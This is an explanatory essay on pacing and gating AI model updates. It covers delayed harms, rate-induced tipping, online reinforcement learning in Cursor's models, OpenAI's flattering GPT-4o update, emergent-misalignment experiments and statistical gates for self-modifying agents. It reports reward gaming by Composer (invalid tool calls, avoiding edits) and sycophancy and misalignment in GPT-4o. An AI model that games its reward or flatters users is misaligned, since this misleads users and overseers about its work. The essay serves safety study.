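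Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one of their simulated epidemics, a planner who cares mostly about production stops at an infection level of 50 if there is no legacy and at 110 if a breakdown is certain. They suggest that such beliefs could explain why Sweden tolerated more infections early in the Covid-19 pandemic than Finland and Norway did. The comparison is only suggestive, since the governments may also have valued lives and economic activity differently.

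The argument is easy to misuse when applied to AI. It concerns a single catastrophe that can be triggered only once, but an AI system can do many kinds of harm. A company that suspects it has already damaged users' trust has just as much reason to worry about a security flaw in its next update. A company that wants to expand also has an interest in believing that the harm is already unavoidable.

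### When it calls for retreat

The second theorem covers problems in which the bracing level is below the stopping level. If the legacy is high enough, the planner should first retreat to limit the damage if the catastrophe arrives. While nothing happens, the legacy falls, and the planner then advances again. The planner ends at the stopping level, or at the old maximum if that was higher. A higher legacy makes the retreat deeper or longer but does not change where the planner ends up.

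Suppose the company can restrict the assistant to a small group of users and restore full use at any time. Each day of full use brings 1 unit of benefit. If harm is on its way, it has about a 1 in 30 chance of arriving on any given day, and it does 600 more units of damage if it arrives under full use. The expected added damage from a day of full use is therefore 20 times the probability that harm is on its way, so the company should restrict use whenever that probability is above 5 percent. After the update with a 10 percent chance of having crossed the point where harm begins, the company would restrict use for about 22 days and then return to full use if no harm had appeared. With a 20 percent chance, it would wait about 47 days.

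Which of the two theorems applies depends on the effect of a small increase from the bracing level. If the increase would raise the damage by a larger percentage than its percentage chance of crossing the threshold, the second theorem applies and retreat can be worthwhile. If the chance of crossing is larger, the first applies. In the epidemic model, the number of deaths after a breakdown depends on how many people are infected, but lost production does not. A planner who cares mainly about deaths therefore has more reason to retreat.

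An AI company has more reason to restrict a system if the harm would grow with the number of people using the system when the harm appears. Restriction does little once the company can no longer affect the damage, for instance after someone has copied the model's weights.

Delay also makes a catastrophe count for less today, which favours taking more risk. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, describe this effect as living on "borrowed time". At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, an average delay of 50 years reduces the weight of the damage to about 29 percent. An average delay of 30 days reduces it by less than half a percent, so the effect matters for ice sheets but hardly at all for most AI updates.

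The model assumes that the delay is the same at every level, so the planner learns as fast during a retreat as before it. This assumption fits AI poorly. Suppose an assistant seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month. With a million users, the company can expect ten cases a month, but if it cuts back to 10,000 users, it has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one. Cutting back limits the damage but also lengthens the delay, so 22 days without observed harm in a small group would justify much less confidence than the calculation suggests.

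### Changes that fail only when they are fast

Some systems have no dangerous level but still fail if they change too quickly. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. A system that would survive a slow change fails under a fast change of the same size because it cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium.

Their simplest model has a system that is always pulled back towards its equilibrium while the equilibrium moves away at a steady speed. The system ends up following at a fixed distance:

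gap = speed of change / speed of adjustment

If the gap grows beyond a certain size, the system stops following.

An assistant's users could behave like this. Suppose a series of updates changes which of its answers need checking, by a total of 30 points on some scale. Each day, users close about a tenth of the gap between their habits and what the assistant now requires. If the gap exceeds 8 points, they lose track of what to check and stop checking. Under the formula, the assistant can then change by up to 0.8 points a day.

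| How the company makes the 30-point change | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points a day, continuously | 5.0 |
| 5 points every 10 days | 7.9 |
| 10 points every 20 days | 11.5 |
| 2 points a day, continuously | 15.5 |

The first three plans have the same pace, but the third fails because its steps are too large. The fourth fails because its pace is too high, and dividing the plan into smaller steps would not help. Small steps therefore help here in a way they do not at a cliff edge, if the company also leaves enough time between them.

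The simple formula can overestimate the safe speed. In one example from Ashwin and colleagues, the pull towards equilibrium weakens as the system falls behind. If the permitted gap is set to the full distance to the point of no return, the formula gives a safe speed four times the true one. Users who are already confused might similarly adjust more slowly to the assistant's changes, so the real limit could be well below 0.8 points a day.

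Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, describe a particle in a well that moves sideways without changing shape. The well always moves 3 units, but the particle escapes if the well moves faster than a critical speed. If the speed is only slightly too high, the escape becomes visible when the well has almost stopped moving. A company could likewise finish a rapid series of updates before it saw that users had stopped keeping up. The damage can also be permanent. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two populations survive when conditions change at a rate of 0.01 and both die out at a rate of 0.03.

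The usual warning signs of lost stability, growing fluctuations and slower recovery from disturbances, are unreliable here because the equilibrium can stay stable throughout rate-induced tipping. Ritchie and Sieber found that fluctuations grew noticeably only after the change had passed its fastest point. In simulations reported in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026), the standard signs also rose in systems that did not tip. It is more useful to measure the gap itself, for instance by planting known errors in the assistant's answers and counting how many of them users catch.

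*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives the clearest AI example of a harm that depends on speed. It models workers who lose their jobs to automation and need retraining, but retraining places are limited. The total number of displaced workers is the same however fast companies adopt the technology. When adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. When it takes 4.4 years, 26 percent do, because queues for retraining are longer and some people give up. The harm grows with speed rather than starting at a critical rate. These figures come from a calibrated simulation, but they show that assessing only the final state can miss a large part of the harm.

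### How long to wait after an update

The length of the wait depends on the delay if harm may appear late, and on how quickly people and other systems adjust if speed is the danger. In the examples, users can keep up with steps of 5 points taken 10 days apart, while the company needs 72 quiet days to bring the legacy down to 1 percent. If both dangers are present, the company has to wait the longer of the two times.

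As with small steps, waiting does little about delayed harm if the company would release the next update whatever happened, though it may still help users adjust. Waiting helps more if the company meanwhile restricts the new version, keeps the old one ready to restore and looks for the specific harms it fears.

The 72-day figure also depends on how the delays are spread around their average. Suppose half of all harms take 5 days on average to appear and the other half take 55, so the overall average is still 30. The legacy then falls faster at first, to 4.4 percent after 14 days, because the quick harms would probably have appeared by then. But the company needs about 94 days to reach 1 percent. If every harm took exactly 30 days to appear, the company would learn nothing from 14 days without harm but could rule out harm after 31.

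### Where the delay distribution could come from

AI companies rarely know this distribution. Their published accounts of faulty updates give a few delays, which vary widely. OpenAI could see within two days that its GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, was faulty, although earlier tests had looked good. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took 34, 15 and 4 days to reverse or fix three changes it made to its products in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the company now plans "soak periods" for some changes.

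Those three figures average about 18 days, but that would be a poor guide to the next update. The 34 days include time when users were already complaining but the company had not yet decided to revert the update. The average also leaves out faults nobody has found, and slow harms are the most likely to be missing.

Finding the cause of a problem can take longer than noticing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' harmless habit of mentioning goblins, which the company first clearly noticed in November 2025. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful personality only after launching GPT-5.4, several months later. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which also picked up the habit.

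Larger collections of incidents are still weak evidence. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53 percent of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks or months later through audits, complaints or reviews. But the sample draws heavily on court cases and regulatory filings, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which few people would call AI.

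A company without its own data could estimate how long harm takes to appear from similar cases, as health authorities did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to *The incubation period during the pandemic of COVID-19*, the 14-day quarantine was based on early observations and the virus's resemblance to two earlier coronaviruses. *The incubation period of COVID-19* later examined 11,545 patients and found an average of 7.1 days, but 10.2 percent took more than 14 days to develop symptoms. About 2.1 percent took more than 21 days, compared with about 5 percent under an exponential distribution with the same average. Fourteen days was a reasonable estimate but too short for about a tenth of these patients, and no earlier technology resembles AI as closely as one coronavirus resembles another.

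Medical statistics also offers a way to estimate delays from a company's own records. Some patients are cured and will never relapse, while others only appear to be cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) describes a model in which the share of patients who have not relapsed by a given time is the cured share plus the share who are uncured but have not yet relapsed. This sum is the denominator of the legacy formula. The model can estimate the cured share and how long the other patients take to relapse, even though nobody can tell which individual patients are cured. A company with records of many updates could similarly estimate the share that will never cause harm and how long harm takes to appear after the others, as long as it included updates with no observed harm.

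If the records stop too early, updates that cause slow harm look safe. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) describes the same problem for patients. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) cites simulations suggesting that a study has lasted long enough when the chance of a later event is below 1 percent. For the update with a 10 percent chance of a crossing and an average delay of 30 days, that takes about ten weeks. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with Composer, would release more than 300 others in that time and would have trouble working out which version had caused a late harm.

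## Retraining a deployed model on live feedback

Cursor can release new versions of Composer often because people using the current version supply the training data for the next. But each version influences how people react, so Cursor is training on data that its own model helped to create.

### From a user's reaction to a new version

Cursor used this method earlier for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn users' behaviour into a reward, the number that training tries to increase. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

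0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by showing only suggestions that users are at least 25 percent likely to accept. Training makes actions more likely when they are well rewarded and less likely when they are penalised. The new version of Tab makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

The method requires reactions to the model that Cursor is about to change. After an update, the old reactions are to a model no longer in use, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh ones. A company that wants to make many small updates this way therefore has to make many releases. For Tab, each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

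In March 2026 Cursor described the same loop for Composer, its model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result within about five hours.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are useful, but they mostly reflect what users notice, so an edit with a hidden security flaw counts as a success if the user keeps it.

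### How far one update may move the policy

An update uses data from the old policy to predict how well a new one will do. The prediction becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ, because the new policy leads to situations that were rare under the old one. For example, if a coding model starts making much larger edits, it has little past feedback on large edits to learn from.

Kakade and Langford addressed this problem in 2002 by mixing two policies. The new policy follows a promising candidate with probability α and the old policy the rest of the time. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α, while the largest possible error grows with its square:

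guaranteed gain = gα − cα²

Suppose g is 1 and c is 5. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.05 when α is 0.1 and falls to zero when α is 0.2. A larger change might still improve the policy, but the calculation no longer guarantees it. As in Brainard's formula, a penalty that grows with the square of the action eventually outweighs the benefit, but here the risk comes from entering unfamiliar situations.

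In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the guarantee to any change of policy. They replaced α with the divergence between the policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. Following the theory exactly would have made the steps very small, so they set a fixed limit on the divergence and looked for the best policy within it. The policies within that limit form the trust region.

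The theory requires the limit to hold in every situation, which is impractical to check. Schulman and colleagues therefore limited the average divergence, which worked about as well in their experiments on tasks such as simulated walking and Atari games. They lost the strict guarantee, but performance still tended to improve with each update.

Most developers who train language models this way use a simpler method from 2017, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It looks at the tokens in the training data and stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio, often about 20 percent. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ratio is a poor measure of the size of a step:

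| Change in a token's probability | New probability divided by old | Within the 20 percent limit? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 |
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 |

PPO blocks the first change and allows the second, although the second moves about nineteen times as much probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that PPO also estimates the divergence from a single sampled token, so chance affects which updates it blocks.

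Qi and colleagues also tested whether a limit is necessary when each adjustment to the weights is already tiny. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to be able to solve, so stable training should have ended with nearly every answer correct. Without a trust region, performance eventually collapsed. At most 0.5 percent of the updates caused the collapse. These updates followed badly scored answers and cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates kept training stable. Because they were so rare, a developer who watched only the average step could have missed them.

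Long answers weaken the theoretical guarantee further. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider an answer of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical theory then allows the predicted gain to be off by up to 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1. Their tighter formulas reduce this error to between about 4 and 8, which is still too large to guarantee an improvement in this example.

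Li and colleagues also prove that the average divergence can be small even when a policy changes greatly in a rare situation. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns an overdose, and an update completely changes the assistant's advice there but nowhere else, the average change is tiny. A large change in a rare situation matters a great deal for an assistant, though it might not in an Atari game.

A trust region limits each update separately, so if every update is allowed to move 1 percent of the probability, twenty updates in the same direction can move 20 percent. Whether they all go in the same direction depends partly on how users respond to each version.

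### When a model changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on recent defaults, it is partly learning from the effects of the previous version.

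They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ measures how sharply the training loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two released models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance from the stable model at least halves in every round. If it is 1 or more, retraining may or may not settle.

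Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be the most accurate one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the flip of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With one set of numbers, retraining settles on predicted probabilities that are 0.125 away from 0.5, but prediction errors are smallest when they are 0.167 away. The more extreme predictions push the outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. A company that minimised its prediction errors might similarly make its users more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

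Farina and Perdomo (2026) say in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that the conditions for settling often fail in practice. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a patient is treated, so the data change abruptly.

Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. With full retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the company moves only halfway to the retrained prediction each time, the prediction eventually swings between about 0.33 and 0.67. If it moves a tenth of the way, theprediction eventually swings between about 0.47 and 0.53. Smaller steps narrow the swings but can't end them, because no single prediction is stable.

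Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. No matter how the models affect the data, a stable mixture exists, and their method finds one with relatively few releases. But the method assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which large language models don't have.

### Overcorrection and self-reinforcement

A one-dimensional example shows when smaller steps help. Let b be the feedback slope, meaning that if the released version is 1 point from the stable score, full retraining produces a version b points from it. A negative b means that the new version lands on the other side. If the company moves only a share, s, of the way to the fully retrained version, then

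new distance = (1 − s + sb) × old distance

Suppose the assistant starts 10 points from the stable score:

| Feedback slope | Step | Multiplier | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | Full | −1.2 | −12 | 14.4 | 20.7 |
| −1.2 | Half | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| +1.2 | Full | 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 | 20.7 |
| +1.2 | Half | 1.1 | 11 | 12.1 | 14.6 |

With a slope of −1.2, the loop overcorrects. Users of an agreeable version might reward contradiction so strongly that the next version is too contrary, and its users might then reward agreement. Any step smaller than about 91 percent of the full one, such as a half step, solves this problem.

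With a slope of +1.2, the loop reinforces itself, as when users' ratings make each version more agreeable than the last. The multiplier is above 1 for any step size. With steps a tenth of the full size it is 1.02, so ten updates increase the fault about as much as one full update. Smaller steps give the company more time to notice the fault, but only if it doesn't compensate by updating more often.

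A trust region limits the distance moved rather than the share. If no update can move the score by more than 1 point, a loop with a slope of −1.2 ends up alternating between half a point above and half a point below the stable score. With a slope of +1.2, the assistant that starts at 10 still moves to 11, 12 and 13 and continues to worsen by a point per update, but the trust region prevents the growth from accelerating.

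*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to estimate the slope from two consecutive updates. If full retraining moves the score by 2 points and then by another 2.4 in the same direction, the slope is 1.2. If the second update moves it back by 2.4, the slope is −1.2. A company could use this estimate to decide whether smaller steps would help. The estimate becomes unreliable if users' habits or other conditions change between updates, and the effects of very small updates may be hard to distinguish from noise.

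Hardt also analyses a remedy for self-reinforcement, a penalty of strength δ that pulls each retrained model's predictions towards zero. The penalty divides the feedback slope by 1 + δ, so a penalty of 0.5 reduces a slope of 1.2 to 0.8, and retraining converges. A company could apply the same idea to an assistant by penalising departures from a trusted earlier version. This penalty would always pull towards that same version, whereas a trust region moves with each new version.

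The penalty limits the fault but doesn't remove it. Suppose full retraining without a penalty turns a flattery score of x into 1 + 1.2x, and the trusted version scores zero. The score then settles at about 3.3 with a penalty of 0.5 and about 0.6 with a penalty of 2. The stronger penalty also holds back useful changes.

### When the model games its reward

Composer twice learned to earn a better reward in ways that did not help users. One case involved tool calls, which Composer sometimes has to make, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

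In the other case, Composer began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits and asking a question avoided the risk of a bad one. Because of a quirk, the reward did nothing to discourage this, and Composer would have made far fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Smaller updates would have slowed the drop in edits but not prevented it.

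Jackson and colleagues don't report how long either fault lasted. With a five-hour cycle, a corrected reward could reach users the same day once someone finds the fault. The researchers argue that live training makes gaming easier to catch than simulated training, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is convincing for broken tool calls, which annoy people, but less so for faults that people enjoy and may not complain about.

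### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 made the model too flattering. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreement. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, also attributes the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

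A modest change in the reward can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal subtracts 3 points for a flattering answer and users' ratings add 2. If the two signals have equal weight, flattery lowers the reward by half a point. Once the ratings have more than 60 percent of the weight, flattery raises the reward, and further training makes the model more flattering. At 70 percent, the gain is half a point. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can't judge an update by how little the reward has changed.

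OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that people were rewarding the wrong behaviour. A longer trial with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

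Late on Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI took a bold step when, after two days of monitoring, it restored the old version and withdrew the whole update, including any parts that worked well. But the usual reason for attenuation hardly applied, because the company already knew how the old version behaved in use. Removing only half of the update would have created another untested combination of changes and left some of the flattery in a product that 500 million people used each week.

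The rollback also removed any risk that OpenAI would train the next version on reactions to the flattering one, though a single update can't show whether that loop would have reinforced itself. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, but afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Misbehaviour that appears within a few steps

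Some experiments suggest that brief training on one task can change a model's behaviour well outside that task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and sometimes expressed a wish to hurt people. They called this emergent misalignment.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in a simpler setting to study when it begins. They trained a very small add-on to a language model on examples such as risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They reported that the training abruptly changed direction as misaligned behaviour appeared. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report that this line of work produced the effect even in models with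 half a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

A later replication only partly confirmed the earlier result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,000 financial questions, alternating between risky and safe answers. At regular intervals, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. The risky answers made the model misaligned, and its training briefly changed direction at around step 200. But this change did not coincide with the misaligned answers, and it did not recur in later rounds.

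Rao and colleagues initially found that 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then resisted further risky training. This result depended largely on the safe answers being longer. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Their scoring could also make a gradual change look sudden, because it counted an answer as misaligned only below 30 out of 100. It would miss a fall from 90 to 35 but register a further fall to 25.

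The largest replication is by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, who tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 programming examples in about 40 steps, once with insecure programs and once with secure ones, and repeated the experiment with a different random seed. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. For those two models, they looked for the last version that was not measurably worse than the one trained on secure programs:

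| Model and run | Last step without measurable misalignment | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 75% |

In the first DeepSeek run, the model's answers to unrelated questions hardly changed until step 8 and then became much worse. By that point it had learned nearly all of the task.

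### Why equal steps can carry unequal risks

These results are a reason not to assume that equal amounts of training change a model equally. In the first DeepSeek run, the first 8 steps taught the model 93 percent of the task without measurable misalignment. The remaining 32 or so steps could add at most 7 percent and caused nearly all of the harm. A developer who tested the model every 20 steps would have found it already misaligned at the first test. Testing every 4 steps would have caught the misalignment within 4 steps of its start. Frequent testing is most useful when the model has almost stopped improving at its task.

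A fixed limit on the number of steps is less reliable. Twenty steps would have been safe in one run of Qwen3-235B but not in the other, although only the random seed differed. The developer has to test each run, including on questions unrelated to the task.

Making each training step smaller can help if it also reduces the total change. Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect GPT-4o during training, so they lowered its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 3 percent of the original. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. But a safeguard that works early in training may fail later. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for restricting changes to selected features inside a model. It worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

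Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty for departing from the original model, similar to the one suggested for a self-reinforcing loop. It was effective against emergent misalignment but made the model worse at learning a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. Mixing in safe examples worked better overall, provided they were examples to which a misaligned model would assign especially low probability, so the content of an update can matter more than its size.

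Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful examples, which are presumably rare in ordinary user feedback. Work by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, is a closer comparison because the models became misaligned after training on harmless ways of gaming a reward. Composer also learned to game its reward, though Jackson and colleagues report no wider misbehaviour. Finding that a model has gamed its reward is still a reason to check its general behaviour, even if the gaming itself did little damage.

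When a company updates its model very often, it also matters which earlier version it compares each new one with. Suppose flattery rises by 0.1 points with each release, and the company's test can detect only differences of at least 1 point. Every version then passes when compared with the one before it, and after 300 releases flattery has risen by 30 points. If the company instead compares each version with the same trusted one, it can detect the rise after ten releases, or about two days at Cursor's fastest pace.

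## Limits on how much a system may modify itself

Cursor's engineers decide when to retrain Composer and which tests each new version must pass. Some AI agents propose changes to themselves, so their developers have to decide in advance which changes an agent may keep and how far the combined changes may take it from the original version.

### What self-modifying systems change today

Most self-modifying agents change the software around their language model, called the harness, and leave the model's weights alone. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that revise their own prompts, memory, workflows, tools and program code. Changing the harness is cheaper than retraining a model, and people can read the changes and compare versions. Weights can change in a similar loop. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment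 in which a program trained new versions of an image classifier and adopted one only after a statistical test.

A system can change substantially even if its weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues report that one system raised a small model's accuracy on spreadsheet tasks from 30 to 78 percent by revising its harness and written instructions. A much stronger model reached 76 percent with optimised instructions alone. Because the small model's weights did not change, a limit on weight changes would not have restricted its improvement.

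The Infinity Machine, Ganesan's research agent, can edit even the procedure it uses to propose edits. It cannot edit the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the spending limits or the gate, which is the test each edit must pass before it takes effect. The gate rejects an edit if the agent's score falls by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or if the agent becomes more than 1.5 times as expensive to run. If an edit produces an unusually large gain, the gate holds it for human review.

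There is little evidence yet of what this agent can do on its own. It tried once to adopt a playbook of lessons it had written, but the gate rejected the playbook because of its cost. Ganesan says the operator's manual changes were decisive for several of the project's results.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a gate has a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting each harmful proposal, and its errors are independent. If an agent makes 100 harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is

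1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If the agent splits every proposal in half, the gate has to run 200 tests, and the chance of accepting at least one harmful change rises to 87 percent. If each accepted half does only half the damage, the expected damage stays the same. But some changes, such as one that lets the agent skip a safety test, are harmful at any size, and the extra tests only add opportunities to accept them by mistake.

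Smaller changes are also harder to test. For a simple test that compares the old and new versions on the same examples, Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is always enough:

n = (2/g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

If a test has a 5 percent chance of accepting a change that brings no gain and a 20 percent chance of rejecting a real gain, it takes about 1,800 comparisons to detect a true gain of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 7,200 to detect a gain of 0.05. Testing two changes that each bring half the gain therefore takes eight times as many comparisons as testing one change that brings the full gain. Better tests can reduce these numbers, but the evidence needed still grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain.

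A gate that tolerates a small loss at each edit can also let those losses add up. If every edit used the Infinity Machine's full allowance, ten edits could lower its score by 0.3, and five could make it more than seven times as expensive to run. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss on an earlier task can grow to the sum of the losses allowed at each update. Researchers who study medical software call this problem bio-creep. It helps to compare every version with the same trusted version, as it does in frequent retraining, and to set one allowance for the whole series of changes.

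### A budget for errors

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues accepts statistical evidence instead and gives the whole series of tests an error budget, δ. This is the total probability of accepting a change that brings no improvement. One way to divide it is to allow the k-th test an error probability of

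α = δ/(k(k + 1))

With a budget of 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests there are. The chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent.

The test works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each fresh example, bets part of it that the new version will do better than the old one. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The first change therefore passes if the money reaches 40 units, while the tenth passes only if it reaches 2,200. The developer can check the total at any time and stop early without weakening the guarantee.

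The guarantee holds only if the developer finalizes the new version before collecting the examples and no change alters the test. It also covers only the chosen score, so a change that improves the score but damages something else can still pass.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that chose settings for a numerical calculation, using 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program relied on a quick check of eight examples, 76.5 percent of runs accepted at least one change that made the program worse. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7 percent versus 75.8 percent), but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate 5 percent test for each change, with no shared budget, did just as well with slightly less work, so the benefit in this experiment came from testing on fresh examples.

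The shared budget reduced errors in simulations with random gains and losses. Between 0.15 and 0.2 percent of runs included an accepted change that brought no improvement, compared with 3 to 4 percent for separate tests. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect. When the largest available gains were small, the budget also blocked most useful changes, with 0.3 accepted per run instead of 1.3. By the tenth test, a real gain of 0.1 had less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

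In the image classifier experiment, the first new version was 12 percentage points more accurate than the old one on 25,000 test draws, and the program adopted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the program kept the version it had. These two decisions show that the procedure can work on a real model, but they provide little evidence about its error rate over a long series.

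A lifetime budget can eventually stop all progress. Wu and colleagues prove that the agent will accept only a finite number of changes if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be. Their formula gives no useful estimate of when the changes will stop. A developer can delay that point by collecting more evidence for later tests, but this makes each change slower.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate with a looser goal. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting any such change. As the agent accepts more changes, TRUST can allow a larger chance of error in the next test. On question-answering and programming tasks, a simpler gate accepted any change that raised the test score, and on average 46 percent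 of the changes it accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.8 percent for TRUST. Agents using TRUST also reached higher final scores than those using gates with stricter guarantees.

Limiting the share of bad changes makes sense for faults that a developer can find and undo. It is a poor rule for irreversible harm, because a 1 percent share still permits ten bad changes among 1,000 accepted ones. A developer could use TRUST for ordinary prompt edits and keep a strict lifetime budget for edits that affect the agent's permissions.

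### Certificates for an agent that produces its own data

An agent that modifies itself also influences the data used to judge it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent designed for this situation. Its language model stays fixed, but the agent can change its harness and how often it uses each of several written strategies. For each round of changes, it produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget the tests used.

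Sengupta's gate for harness edits builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for the shift that an edit causes in the agent's own results:

corrected gain = lowest plausible gain − sensitivity × shift

For example, if the lowest plausible gain is 0.04, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the shift is 0.1, the corrected gain is −0.01, and a gate with no tolerance for losses rejects the edit. The sensitivity plays the same role as in performative prediction. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate it while the agent is running, so the developer has to choose a value, and the accuracy of the correction depends on that choice.

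Other researchers had already proved that the individual parts of the system work, including tests that stay valid when checked repeatedly. Sengupta proves no new theorem and only conjectures that the guarantees still hold when the agent generates its own data and proposals. The certificates document each decision, but nobody has proved that the whole system keeps errors within the budget.

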